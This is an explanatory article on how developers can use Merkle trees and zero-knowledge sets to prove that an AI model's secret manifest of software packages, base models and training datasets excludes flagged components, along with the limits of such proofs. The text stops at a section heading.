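# Proving That an AI Model's Hidden Training-Data or Dependency List Excludes Flagged Components

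## The claim to be proved and what it depends on

AI developers build models largely from existing text and image collections, earlier models that they retrain, and open-source software packages. Some of this material later turns out to contain problems such as stolen records or corrupted examples that someone planted. Customers and regulators then want to know whether a particular model was built with it, but the developer often wants to keep its list of components secret. Since 2003, cryptographers have had a tool for a narrow version of this conflict. It lets the holder of a secret list prove that a named item is not on the list without revealing the list's contents. In 2026, researchers began to apply it to lists of software components.

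Suppose a hospital is about to buy a model for drafting discharge letters. The publisher of X, a public dataset of clinical notes, has just withdrawn it after finding real patients' names in it. The hospital asks the developer whether it used X to build the model. The developer says no but declines to show its data list. The hospital has only the developer's word, and the developer has the most to lose by saying yes.

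That case is invented, but a similar one arises in software. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital IT operator on the morning that news breaks of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Java logging component Log4j. The operator runs a clinical system from an outside vendor and has to choose between disconnecting it, which may disrupt care unnecessarily, and leaving it on, which may expose patient data. To decide, the operator needs to know only whether the vendor's product contains the flawed component. The vendor may have commercial reasons not to reveal the other components, and those same reasons give it an incentive to play down the problem.

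### Manifests and hazard lists

The manifest is the developer's list of the software packages, base models (existing models that the developer trained further) and data sources that went into the model. For ordinary software, the standard form of such a list is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad set the current baseline in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). They ask for each component's name, version, producer and identifiers, among other fields, and expect the list to include transitive dependencies, the components that other components rely on.

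An SBOM of this kind can be valid and still omit training data, because CISA allows authors to leave out files that are not code. An AI SBOM extends the inventory to models, datasets and how they were produced. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for one in May 2026. For each dataset, they include its name, an identifier, a hash (explained below), the origin of the data and any other dataset from which it largely derives. For each model, they include its lineage, such as the predecessor that the developer fine-tuned or distilled.

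The hazard list contains the flagged identifiers that the verifier wants excluded. The verifier is whoever checks the proof, such as a customer, regulator or auditor. For software, public databases of known vulnerabilities can serve as hazard lists, and one hazard can have several entries. Sorger and colleagues tested their system with a vulnerability that affects eleven package identifiers, and a program is free of it only if it contains none of them.

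With an open manifest, the verifier can simply read the list and conclude that X is excluded if it does not appear. CISA considers supporting this inference one purpose of an SBOM. If the SBOM does not list a component, a recipient should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in that component does not affect them. Supporting the same inference is difficult when the verifier cannot read the list.

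### Hashes, commitments and proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, and changing one character of the input gives an entirely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an input from its hash unless they can guess the input.

Dataset names are easy to guess, so if a developer published the bare hash of each entry in its manifest, an outsider could hash the names of ten thousand well-known datasets and look for matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value. In a simple version, the developer picks a long random string r, computes c = H(r ‖ m), where m is the data, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", and publishes only c. The commitment hides the data because outsiders cannot test guesses about m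 without knowing r. It also binds the developer to the original data, because the developer cannot later produce a different m that yields the same c.

Committing to a whole manifest this way would leave the developer with an awkward choice, because to prove anything about one entry it would have to reveal all of them. A Merkle tree allows it to open a single entry. Suppose the manifest has four entries. The developer hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs:

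h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)  and  h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

and finally computes the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), which it publishes. To show that the third entry is in the tree, it hands over that entry together with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result equals the published root. The two extra hashes are the authentication path. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a manifest with a million entries needs a path of only about twenty hashes.

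A Merkle path can show that an entry is in the manifest, but not that one is absent, because a missing entry has no leaf and therefore no path. The path also leaks information. Its length hints at the size of the manifest, and a verifier may be able to guess the entries behind neighbouring hashes if the developer did not randomise them. Zero-knowledge sets, introduced by Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian in 2003, avoid both problems. The developer commits to a set and can then prove, for any item the verifier names, either that the item is in the set (an inclusion proof) or that it is not (an exclusion proof). Neither proof reveals anything else about the set, including its size.

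Such proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which have three defining properties. Completeness means that if X is not in the committed set and both sides follow the procedure, the hospital's check succeeds. Soundness means that if X is in the set, the developer cannot make an exclusion proof for X that passes, except with a probability too small to matter. Zero knowledge means that the hospital learns from the proof only that X is absent from the set, although it can combine this with what it knows from elsewhere.

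All three properties concern a statement about the committed set. The hospital asked about a model.

### Why developers hide the manifest, and why hiding it is not enough

Vendors commonly treat the list as a trade secret. Sorger and colleagues cite a Berkeley project on SBOM escrow, which observed that vendors resist sharing SBOMs because they can disclose closely held information, and point to Cisco, which releases its SBOMs through a request process and marks them "proprietary and confidential". *SBOM Myths vs Facts* (2021), from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that led the early work on SBOMs, gives the stock reply that a list of ingredients is not a recipe, and adds that an SBOM contains references to components but none of their code. The reply has some force for conventional software. It probably has less for an AI model, where the choice of data sources is a good part of the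 recipe, and a competitor who learned which collections a developer had licensed could license them too.

Developers also have legal reasons to keep the list private. Contracts sometimes forbid them to name a supplier, in which case NTIA has the SBOM show a "known unknown" in place of the component. For AI, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group proposes listing each dataset's sensitivity, including whether it contains personal or copyright-protected material. A developer that fills in this field candidly and shares the document has recorded, in machine-readable form, much of what a claimant would otherwise have to discover.

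Developers also argue that a manifest helps attackers, and at least one experiment has tested this. Jiarou Deng, Yang Yang and Michael Rushanan (2025) started with a real medical device's SBOM, which complied with US Food and Drug Administration rules and had been stripped of identifying details. According to Yuran's *SBOM Transparency v. Exposure* (2025), they used a large language model to extract the known vulnerabilities from the SBOM and generate an attack plan, then tried the attack in an isolated software container. Sorger and colleagues put the exploit success rate at 77%. Deng, Yang and Rushanan recommended giving regulators, clinical users and the general public different levels of detail.

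The 77% figure shows that an attack planned from an SBOM can often succeed, but not how much the SBOM contributed, because neither account mentions a comparison in which the same attacker worked without it. The study is usually described as "controlled", but that refers to the sealed test environment. The figure also comes from one device, and from a study led by the chief scientist of Harbor Labs, the company that Yuran heads. Chris Hughes, a security adviser at the firm Endor and a fellow at CISA, grants in ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'* that an SBOM can serve as an attacker's roadmap, but adds that attackers seem to be doing just fine already. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since SBOMs do help attackers, but by an unknown amount. The study applies to AI models only by analogy. An attacker who knows which public base model a product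 is built on could rehearse against the public copy, and one who knows which websites feed the training data could try to plant something there, but the experiment tested neither.

Many vendors compromise by showing the manifest under a confidentiality agreement. But a customer who has held the full list can leak it, or keep a copy after the contract ends and continue checking it against each newly published vulnerability, as Sorger and colleagues note. In *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange*, Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues (2025) add that such agreements scale badly because they cover the direct customer but not the firms further down the chain that build on the customer's product.

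Full secrecy, though, leaves the verifier with nothing to check. Abu Ishgair and colleagues treat software producers as untrusted in their threat model, because business incentives may lead them to omit entries or alter version numbers to pass an audit. Even if an unsupported assurance was honest when given, the developer can quietly revise its list after a new hazard becomes public, deny that an earlier list was official, or give the regulator one list and customers another. Secrecy also has drawbacks for the developer. Under the CISA guidance, an author must declare what it withholds, and recipients may treat an SBOM that lacks essential component data as incomplete.

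### Four links between the proof and the model

A commitment with exclusion proofs looks like the way out, and for part of the problem it is. What the hospital wants to establish is that the developer built this model without X. That claim holds if four separate statements hold:

1. X's identifier is absent from the committed set. This is a statement about strings of characters: the exact string that the verifier asked about is not among the strings that the developer committed to.

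2. The commitment belongs to this model. A developer with several models could answer from the manifest of a cleaner one, or from that of an earlier version. Something has to tie the published commitment to the particular weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that the hospital will be using.

3. The committed manifest is true and complete. Every ingredient that went into the model has to be on the list, under its right name. If the developer left X off before making the commitment, whether by fraud or by oversight, the exclusion proof for X will pass.

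4. Absence from the manifest means absence of the hazard. An honest and complete list may show no X while the patients' notes are in the model all the same, because another dataset copied them, or because the developer started from a base model whose makers had trained on X. Here the question is whether X's identifier is a good enough stand-in for the thing that the hospital fears.

The set proof secures only the first link, but it is easy to over-read because it meets the standard of soundness described above. Sorger and colleagues write that after checking a proof the consumer "knows with certainty" whether the vulnerability affects the software, but they qualify this in their list of limitations. The system assumes the SBOM is accurate, so a missing entry can lead to an artifact being "incorrectly proven safe". A mismatch between the identifiers in the SBOM and those in the vulnerability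 database can also undermine a proof. Sorger and colleagues also assume that suppliers generate honest SBOMs, while acknowledging that suppliers have incentives not to.

The third link is also a real concern. Özkan (2024), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, found that malicious insiders can stealthily manipulate the generation of SBOMs across popular programming languages, so a list can be false before anyone commits to it, without the company's management knowing. Cryptography applied afterwards only preserves the false list. Abu Ishgair and colleagues can use their system to prove that nobody has tampered with an SBOM since its creation, but they consider its completeness and accuracy considerably harder to check, because a checker has to compare the list with outside data about the software.

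Suppose the hospital treats the exclusion proof as certain and, for illustration, gives each of the three remaining links a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. Its confidence that the model is free of X should then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Better evidence about how the developer compiled the manifest would raise that figure, but a stronger exclusion proof would not, because the hospital already treats the proof as certain.

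Inclusion proofs are easier to trust than exclusion proofs. If the developer proves that X is in the manifest, the hospital still needs to know that the manifest belongs to this model, but it hardly matters whether the rest of the list is complete, and a developer has little reason to list an embarrassing component it didn't use. An exclusion proof benefits the developer that offers it, and it shows that X wasn't used only if the manifest is complete.

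## Writing the manifest so that absence can be tested

An exclusion proof compares exact strings, so it works only if the developer and the verifier encode items in the same way, as Sorger and colleagues note. Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) describe another system for software in *TrustBOM*. It hashes each package identifier with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and uses the hash as a position in a Merkle tree that has one leaf for every possible hash. A leaf holds 1 if the package is present and 0 if it is not. `Django` and `django` hash to unrelated leaves, so a developer that committed to one spelling can truthfully prove that the other is absent.

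An entry that almost matches a flagged component therefore counts as not matching it. What a proof means depends largely on how the developer named the entries, usually before anyone had flagged a component.

### Packages

Software has the best-developed identifiers. The *Package-URL specification*, from the standards body Ecma's committee TC54, defines a package URL, or PURL, as seven parts in the order `scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`. Only the scheme, type and name are required. For example, version 1.11.1 of the Python framework Django is `pkg:pypi/django@1.11.1`.

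A match on a full PURL catches one release of one package from one registry, but misses the same code under another label. *PURL TYPES*, package-url's list of naming rules, includes version 7.50.3 of the download tool curl twice in its examples, as `pkg:deb/debian/curl@7.50.3-1` on Debian and `pkg:rpm/fedora/curl@7.50.3-1.fc25` on Fedora (qualifiers omitted). A verifier that checked only for the Debian string would miss the Fedora package.

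The PURL specification treats a version as an opaque string with no built-in order, so a verifier cannot directly check a set of PURLs for "any release before 2.15". The verifier has to list every affected release and obtain a proof for each, as Sorger and colleagues do. A developer could also commit to each package without its version, which would add a second entry per package. One exclusion proof for `pkg:pypi/django` would then rule out every release of Django.

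A manifest has a modest number of entries. Sorger and colleagues tried their system on four open-source projects, whose SBOMs ranged from 233 components (Kubernetes) to 2,308 (Strapi). Hazard lists can be much longer. Nguyen and colleagues count 6,125 known vulnerable packages for Java's Maven registry, 17,594 vulnerabilities for Python's PyPI and 214,233 for JavaScript's npm.

Each registry has its own spelling rules. Python package names must be in lower case with dashes instead of underscores, Dart names use underscores, and Hugging Face model names are case-sensitive. SBOM tools apply such rules unevenly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the same kind of component gets different PURLs depending on whether its version appears as a commit hash, a URL or an ordinary version number. *SBOMproof* (2025) compared the PURLs that several tools generated for the same Debian data and found that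 they differed substantially, with only minor overlap between the tools from Anchore and Google. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) put average agreement between tools about which packages a program contains at roughly 8% to 13%. Some of the disagreement comes from missing entries. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that two popular tools, Trivy and Syft, read a common type of Python dependency file and listed only the direct dependencies specified with an exact version.

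These studies compare tools with one another, so they don't show which tool is right. A reader of an open SBOM may notice an oddly spelled entry, which limits the damage. When the list is hidden, the verifier checks the correct spelling and receives a valid exclusion proof, even though the component is listed under the odd spelling. Nguyen and colleagues use a versioned, open-source program to convert SBOMs into trees. This makes the conversion repeatable, but it cannot correct a version that the SBOM tool misidentified.

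### Base models

A developer can identify a base model by its name, by a hash of its weights or by its ancestry.

Models on Hugging Face, the large public repository of models and datasets, can be named with their own PURL type. The version in the PURL is a Git commit hash, which identifies one state of the model's repository. The hash changes whenever the owner edits any file in the repository, including the description, even if the weights stay the same. Matching on this PURL detects a download of that exact state but misses the same weights from a later commit or from another user's copy. Each model needs one entry, or two if the developer also lists the name without the commit.

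A weight hash identifies an identical file under any name, but it fails if someone saves the weights in another format, splits them across files or stores the numbers at lower precision. It also depends on which file is hashed. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines the model reference as a SHA-256 hash of either the model binary or an export to one of two exchange formats, and the same model would have a different hash in each. For weight hashes to be useful, a developer should commit to a hash of every file it downloaded, which usually means a handful of entries.

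Ancestry means listing the model the base model came from, that model's predecessor, and so on. If a regulator flags an early model, matching on ancestry catches every descendant that lists it as an ancestor, which matching on a name or weight hash cannot do. Listing ancestry adds few entries, since most chains are short, but the developer can list only the ancestors that earlier developers disclosed.

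### Training data

Datasets have no comparable standard name. In November 2025, *PURL TYPES* defined types for models on Hugging Face and MLflow but none for datasets. The catch-all type, `generic`, can carry a download address and a checksum, but two people using it for the same dataset could easily write different strings. The developer and verifier have to agree on a scheme and on the unit it applies to.

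| Unit | A match catches | It misses | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset name and version | The dataset as its publisher released it | Renamed copies, extracts, and collections that contain it | One per dataset, often dozens |
| Web domain | Everything that the developer collected from a flagged site | The same text on another site or inside a ready-made dataset | One per domain, up to millions for a web crawl |
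| File hash | A byte-identical file under any name | The same records after compression, sorting or conversion | One per file, often thousands |
| Document hash | An identical record in any dataset | A record that differs by one character | One per record, up to billions |

Web domains can also be too broad. If the hazard is one page on a large hosting site, a developer that used only other pages from the site cannot prove the domain's absence.

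A verifier can ask about a hashed file or record only if it knows the hash. In the example of the hospital and the withdrawn dataset X, the hospital should not hold other patients' notes in order to hash them. The publisher of X would therefore have to release the hashes with its withdrawal notice, using the same hashing method as the developer.

Developers also have to choose the manifest's unit early. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that tracks the source of individual records and tokens in a training set, and notes as a limitation that users cannot add this provenance to existing datasets. The tool also traces only one step, from raw data to final output, so it would not show that the raw data was itself a copy.

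A developer can put names, domains and hashes in the same set, each prefixed with a label such as `domain:` or `sha256:`. The published commitment stays the same size, and the verifier can test for absence at whichever level suits the hazard.

### What the G7 elements and the file formats record

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted its minimum elements into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM document, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The models cluster has thirteen elements: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, general properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence and external references. The datasets cluster has ten: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence.

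Model identifiers are reasonably well specified. An author should use common schemes such as PURLs and list every identifier a model has. For datasets, the group asks for an unambiguous identifier and gives "Dataset URL, URI, etc." as examples. Dataset entries lack the version, timestamp and hash algorithm that model entries have. A publisher can replace a dataset's contents without changing its address, and a verifier who doesn't know which algorithm produced a hash may compute a different hash from the same file.

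The elements also include ancestry, but mix it with other information. "Model description" covers a model's lineage along with its capabilities and known limitations. "Dataset dependency relationship" covers the dataset from which another dataset largely derives, but it is mostly meant for the software used to create and maintain the data. If a developer committed each element as a single entry, an ancestor's name would be only part of a longer entry, and a query for that name would produce a valid exclusion proof even though the ancestor was listed. The developer therefore has to enter each ancestor separately.

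The group writes that its voluntary elements create no requirements, standards or legislation, but that some may already be legal obligations in some jurisdictions. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts these elements with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will bind companies once in effect. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the document to change as the technology develops.

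The two dominant SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe models and data. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added an AI profile and a Dataset profile. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the Dataset profile covers provenance (origins, sources, suppliers and collection), a description of the data, its intended use, and risks such as bias or sensitive content. CycloneDX instead extends its list of components. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal on GitHub for the SBOM-scoring tool sbomqs, maps a model to a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a training dataset to one of type "data", with further details in an attached model card.

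The formats leave many choices to their users. Radanliev and colleagues extended CycloneDX 1.5 with custom fields for the model hash and the sources of training data. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its security framework field by field with both formats and found minimal overlap with CycloneDX 1.6, but the comparison mostly covered security evidence and offers little guidance on how to name a dataset. For an exclusion proof, the format matters less than what the developer extracts from it. Two files can describe the same dataset in different structures, so the developer should commit to the identifier and not the surrounding record.

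### How complete AI SBOMs are in practice

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information is publicly available. From 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face, they kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran a generator from the security organisation OWASP on each one. It reads the model's repository, writes an AI SBOM in CycloneDX format and scores the result out of 100. Documentation of the kind found in model cards counts for 30 points, required fields, metadata and basic component details for 20 each, and external references for 10. The tool deducts points for missing critical fields.

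The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Every file had all the required fields and a PURL for the model, but model-card documentation was the weakest category, averaging 19.51%. Only 38,542 of the files (39.35%) named any dataset, which matters most for exclusion proofs. The published breakdown by field has no entry for the base model or for a hash of the weights.

A filled field can also lack useful information. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that went beyond placeholder text. Similarly, the 39.35% of files with a dataset field may not list every dataset.

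Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in every file, and it seems unlikely that no publisher among nearly 98,000 had written anything on either subject. The study also measured public documentation, and a developer writing a private manifest knows more about its own work than it publishes. The figures matter most for base models that the developer took from someone else, because it may have only the public record for those. For about 60% of the models in the study, that record yields an AI SBOM that lists no datasets.

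The trouble with weight hashes is that one base model can circulate in many files, each with a different hash. Erfan and colleagues found, for example, that the 269 models with the top score came mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and that many were redistributed or lower-precision copies.

### Rules for a usable manifest

Every item needs one canonical name. The developer and verifier should generate it with the same published program, which standardizes letter case, removes stray characters and puts the item's version in a fixed format before anyone computes a hash. The developer should publish the program's version with the commitment, because a later release of the program may produce a different name for the same item.

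The manifest also has to include the other names an item goes by. CISA asks for all known identifiers of a component, wants formats to allow alternate names, and suggests treating copied-and-pasted code as a named copy of the original project. A similar rule for data would require the developer to list a mirror under both its own name and its source's name. The developer can usually do this better than the verifier, because a verifier can add known mirrors to its hazard list but can't see which obscure copy the developer downloaded.

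Often the developer won't know either. *DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 74 brain-tumour datasets on Hugging Face. It selected some whose licence forbids derivative works, and others with looser or unspecified licences that were not described as derived from existing data. It still found exact duplicate samples among them. The sample is small and comes from one medical specialty, and some datasets may share images because they drew on a common source. Even so, the duplicates show that a dataset's own description is weak evidence of where its contents came from.

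The manifest should list each dataset in a collection separately. Many datasets are bundles of earlier ones, and if the manifest lists only the bundle, a developer could produce a valid proof that a flagged dataset is not on the list even though the bundle contains it. *Dataset Collections* (2026), which examines 3D medical images, describes reuse between datasets as often undocumented and proposes a short metadata profile called MAP. MAP has a section for the source datasets and another for how the curators handled duplicates. A developer could turn the list of sources directly into manifest entries.

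The same goes for the ancestors of a base model, together with their datasets where these are known. Where they are unknown, the manifest should record the gap. Otherwise a developer who does not know whether a flagged component was used could produce the same exclusion proof as one who knows it was not. CISA already asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. In a hidden set, a fixed string such as `unknown:training-data` could mark the gap. The verifier would also ask for an exclusion proof for that string, which a developer with an undocumented base model could not supply.

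### A valid proof for a model that contains the flagged data

Suppose the developer in the hospital example built its model from 300 packages, one base model and 12 datasets. Its manifest has 313 entries, all correctly spelled. The hospital asks about X, whose agreed identifier is `dataset:clinical-archive/x-notes@2`. One of the 12 datasets is `dataset:medtext-tools/discharge-corpus@1`. This is a copy of X that another user uploaded under a new name, but the developer doesn't know that.

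With the tree that Nguyen and colleagues use, the developer hashes the 313 strings, sets the 313 corresponding leaves to 1 and publishes the root. The hospital later sends the identifier of X. The developer hashes it, finds a 0 at the corresponding leaf and builds a proof. The proof passes only if the leaf is 0, its position equals the hash of the hospital's string, and the path from the leaf leads to the published root. All three conditions hold. The developer has not lied and the cryptography has worked as intended, but the hospital receives a valid exclusion proof for X even though the model was trained on the notes from X.

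The rule about aliases and mirrors would have prevented this. If the developer had traced the copy to its source, it would have added X under its original name as entry 314, and no exclusion proof for X could have passed. The other rules would not have helped, because the mirror's name was already canonical, the dataset was not a collection, and the base model was not involved.

If the uploader concealed the source, the developer can still apply the rule through file hashes. If each of the 12 datasets has 40 files, hashing them adds 480 entries, for a total of 793. The hospital then asks about the hashes of X's files, and the developer cannot produce an exclusion proof for any file that the uploader left unchanged. If the uploader converted the files to another format, the file hashes no longer match, but hashes of the individual notes do, provided that both sides extract the text in the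 same way. At 200,000 notes per dataset, hashing the notes adds another 2.4 million entries.

### Near-duplicates

Document hashes fail if the uploader corrected a typo in each note. The two sides can reduce the problem by ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing when they hash, and the ordinary exclusion proof still works. Larger changes need a method that measures similarity, which an exclusion proof does not do by itself.

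For images, the usual tool is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint designed so that similar pictures get similar values. Two pictures count as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differ in no more than a few bits. Suppose the fingerprint has 64 bits and the limit is 4. To show by exclusion proofs that the manifest contains nothing close to a flagged image, the developer would have to exclude every fingerprint within that distance:

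1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121 proofs.

Nguyen and colleagues measured about 0.9 seconds per excluded identifier, so excluding every fingerprint within 4 bits of a single flagged image would take about a week. Another kind of proof establishes that every fingerprint in the committed list is more than 4 bits away from the flagged one. The computation this requires grows with the number of images in the manifest, whereas the computation for an exclusion proof in their system does not depend on the number of entries.

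For text, MinHash fits exclusion proofs better. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, applies many different hash functions to the runs, and keeps the smallest value that each function produces. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index J, here the share of word runs that they have in common. The developer groups the values into b bands of r values each and hashes each band into a single string. Two documents then share at least one band string with probability

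1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

Band strings are ordinary strings, so the developer can commit to them like any other entries. The verifier computes the band strings of a flagged document and asks for an exclusion proof for each. With 20 bands of 5 values, a copy with J = 0.8 would pass all 20 proofs only about once in 2,800 cases, but a looser copy with J = 0.5 would pass about 53% of the time. The 2.4 million notes would produce 48 million entries. Both sides would also have to agree on the hash functions before the developer commits. The check misses translations and thorough paraphrases, which share almost no word runs with their source, and text that another model wrote after training on X.

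False alarms are also a problem. Discharge letters share a lot of standard wording, so a harmless letter might have J = 0.3 with one of the notes in X, which gives it nearly a 5% chance of sharing a band with that note. If the developer's data contains a hundred such letters, and collisions are roughly independent, at least one letter will almost certainly collide. The developer then cannot complete the set of exclusion proofs, even though it never used X, and would have to show the colliding letter to an auditor to settle the matter.

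## How a zero-knowledge set proves absence

Once the developer and the verifier have agreed how to write each identifier, the developer needs a way to prove that a flagged identifier is missing from the list without revealing the list. Ordinary Merkle trees can prove absence with small changes, but their proofs reveal part of the list.

### Merkle trees that prove absence

One change is to sort the entries before building the tree. If X is absent, the developer opens the two neighbouring entries between which X would fall, and the verifier checks that they occupy adjacent leaves and that X belongs between them. The hospital then knows that X is missing, but it has also learned two things the developer used. It can ask about a string just after the second entry to learn the next one, and repeat this to read the whole list. The method also relies on the tree being in order. A dishonest developer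 could put X in the wrong place, then use two other leaves to prove it absent and X's own leaf to prove it present.

Nguyen and colleagues use a sparse Merkle tree, which has a leaf for every possible hash, so a proof of absence doesn't need neighbouring entries. But if the developer shows the path from X's empty leaf to the root, the hospital receives 256 sibling hashes, most of which cover empty subtrees. All empty subtrees of the same height have the same hash, which makes a tree with 2²⁵⁶ leaves manageable. Anyone can compute those hashes, so the hospital can see which siblings are empty. If a sibling three levels below the root is empty, the manifest contains no identifiers whose hashes start with that sibling's three-bit prefix, which rules out an eighth of all possible identifiers.

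The path also reveals the approximate size of the manifest. With the 313 entries in the hospital example, most siblings are occupied for about the first eight levels, and most are empty below that. Near the eighth level, a sibling often covers exactly one entry. The hospital can try to identify that entry by testing well-known names, as it could with a list of bare hashes.

The developer could keep the path secret and provide only a zero-knowledge proof that a suitable path exists. But if the leaves hold only 1 or 0, the root depends only on the entries, so a competitor could still guess the entries and check each guess against the published root. Suppose the competitor knows most of the manifest from an earlier release and is unsure about only 20 items. That leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, possible manifests, each with its own root. If the competitor changes one item at a time, each new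 root takes 256 hashes to compute, so the whole search takes about 270 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The competitor can then tell from the matching root which of the 20 items the developer used, without the developer finding out about the search.

Hashing the root together with a secret random value stops this attack, as long as the developer never shows a path openly. If it does, every leaf needs its own random value. Empty subtrees then no longer have a known hash, so the developer would have to fill in 2²⁵⁶ leaves to compute the root.

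In *Zero-Knowledge Sets*, Micali, Rabin and Kilian also considered a generic zero-knowledge proof that X differs from every entry on a committed list. Such a proof gets longer as the list does, so its length reveals an upper limit on the number of entries. They knew of techniques that avoid this, but did not think these led to practical solutions. Their own construction lets the developer commit to an empty subtree without building it, and build the missing part only if somebody asks about it.

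### Genuine and fake commitments

The construction starts from a reference string, a public string of random bits that the developer must not be able to choose. Everyone follows the same fixed procedure to derive from it two large primes p and q, where q divides p − 1, and two numbers g and h. Both g and h have q distinct powers modulo p. The string also fixes a hash function H with a k-bit output.

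Computing gˣ mod p from x is easy, but there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to recover x from the result when the primes are large enough. Recovering x is called the discrete logarithm problem. Since h is a power of g, h = gᵗ for some exponent t, and the scheme depends on nobody knowing t.

To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random r and computes

c = gᵐhʳ mod p.

This is a Pedersen commitment, and the developer opens it by revealing m and r. On its own, c reveals nothing about m, even to someone with unlimited computing power, because for every possible m there is an r that gives the same c. The commitment is binding only as long as the developer does not know t. A developer that could open c both as (m, r) and as (m′, r′) could work out t = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) mod q.

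Micali and colleagues turn this weakness into a tool. They give each node of the tree its own number b to use in place of h, so that its commitment becomes c = gᵐbʳ. The developer makes b from a secret random exponent e, in one of two ways:

- If the node is an entry's leaf or lies above one, b = hᵉ. The developer does not know b as a power of g, so it can open the commitment only to the original m. This is a genuine commitment.
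- If there are no entries at or below the node, b = gᵉ. The developer knows the exponent and can open the commitment to any value it likes. This is a fake commitment.

In both cases b looks like a random number, so an outsider cannot tell a genuine commitment from a fake one.

This example of a fake commitment uses numbers too small to be secure. Let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. The developer picks e = 3, which gives b = 8, and commits to 0 with r = 5. The commitment is 2⁰ × 8⁵ mod 23 = 16. To open it to 7 later, the developer computes a new r as 5 − 7/3 modulo 11, which is 10. The commitment still matches, because 2⁷ × 8¹⁰ mod 23 is also 16. Without knowing e, the developer would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find the new r.

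### A tree with three entries

Micali and colleagues illustrate the tree with three-bit hashes and the set S = {000, 010, 111}. The full tree has 15 nodes, each labelled with the bits on the path to it from the root. The developer builds the paths from the root to the three entries, then adds the frontier, which is every other node whose parent is on one of those paths.

| Level | On a path to an entry (genuine) | Frontier (fake) | Not built |
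|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | root | – | – |
| 1 | 0, 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 00, 01, 11 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 000, 010, 111 | 001, 011, 110 | 100, 101 |

Pruning saves only two nodes in this example, but in a full-size tree with 256-bit hashes and 313 entries, it lets the developer build about 160,000 nodes instead of roughly 2²⁵⁷.

The developer works from the bottom up. It commits to a fixed non-zero value at each of the three entries and to 0 at each frontier node. For every other node, it hashes together the c and b of the node's two children and commits to the result. It then publishes the root's c and b, which together are the commitment to the whole set.

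To prove that 010 is in the set, the developer opens the commitments at 010, 01, 0 and the root. It also shows c and b for the nodes beside the path (011, 00 and 1) without opening them. The hospital checks that the leaf holds the non-zero value, that each parent's value is the hash of its children, that each commitment opens correctly, and that the root commitment matches the published numbers. The developer reveals e for each node on the path, and the hospital checks that b = hᵉ, which shows that the commitments are genuine.

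An exclusion proof for 011 looks much the same, except that the leaf opens to 0 and the developer reveals no e. The hospital sees c and b for the neighbouring leaf 010, but cannot tell that 010 holds an entry.

The proof for 101 takes more work, because the developer never built that leaf. The path stops at node 10. The developer could simply open node 10 to 0, but that would tell the hospital that 100 is absent as well, and in a large tree it would give away the size of the set. It therefore builds the missing part:

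1. It creates leaves 100 and 101, each with a fake commitment to 0.
2. It hashes the c and b of the two leaves together to get the value m that node 10 should have held.
3. It uses its secret exponent for node 10 to find a new r that opens the old commitment to m, as in the example with small numbers.
4. It hands over the path from 101 through 10 and 1 to the root.

The commitment at node 10 has not changed, so neither has the root. The hospital receives a path of the normal length and cannot tell from it that the developer only just made the last part. If someone asks about 100 later, the developer has to reuse the same two leaves, since two different versions would expose node 10 as fake. The developer can store the new nodes or regenerate them each time from a short secret seed.

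According to Micali and colleagues, committing takes at most 2k hashes and 2k exponentiations (calculations of the form gˣ mod p) per entry. Producing an exclusion proof takes at most the same number of each, as does checking a proof, while the developer can look up an inclusion proof in a table. With k = 256, committing to the 313-entry manifest takes up to about 160,000 exponentiations, and each exclusion proof takes up to 512. Adding the 2.4 million note hashes from the earlier example would raise the maximum for committing to about 1.2 billion exponentiations.

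### Why nobody can prove both answers

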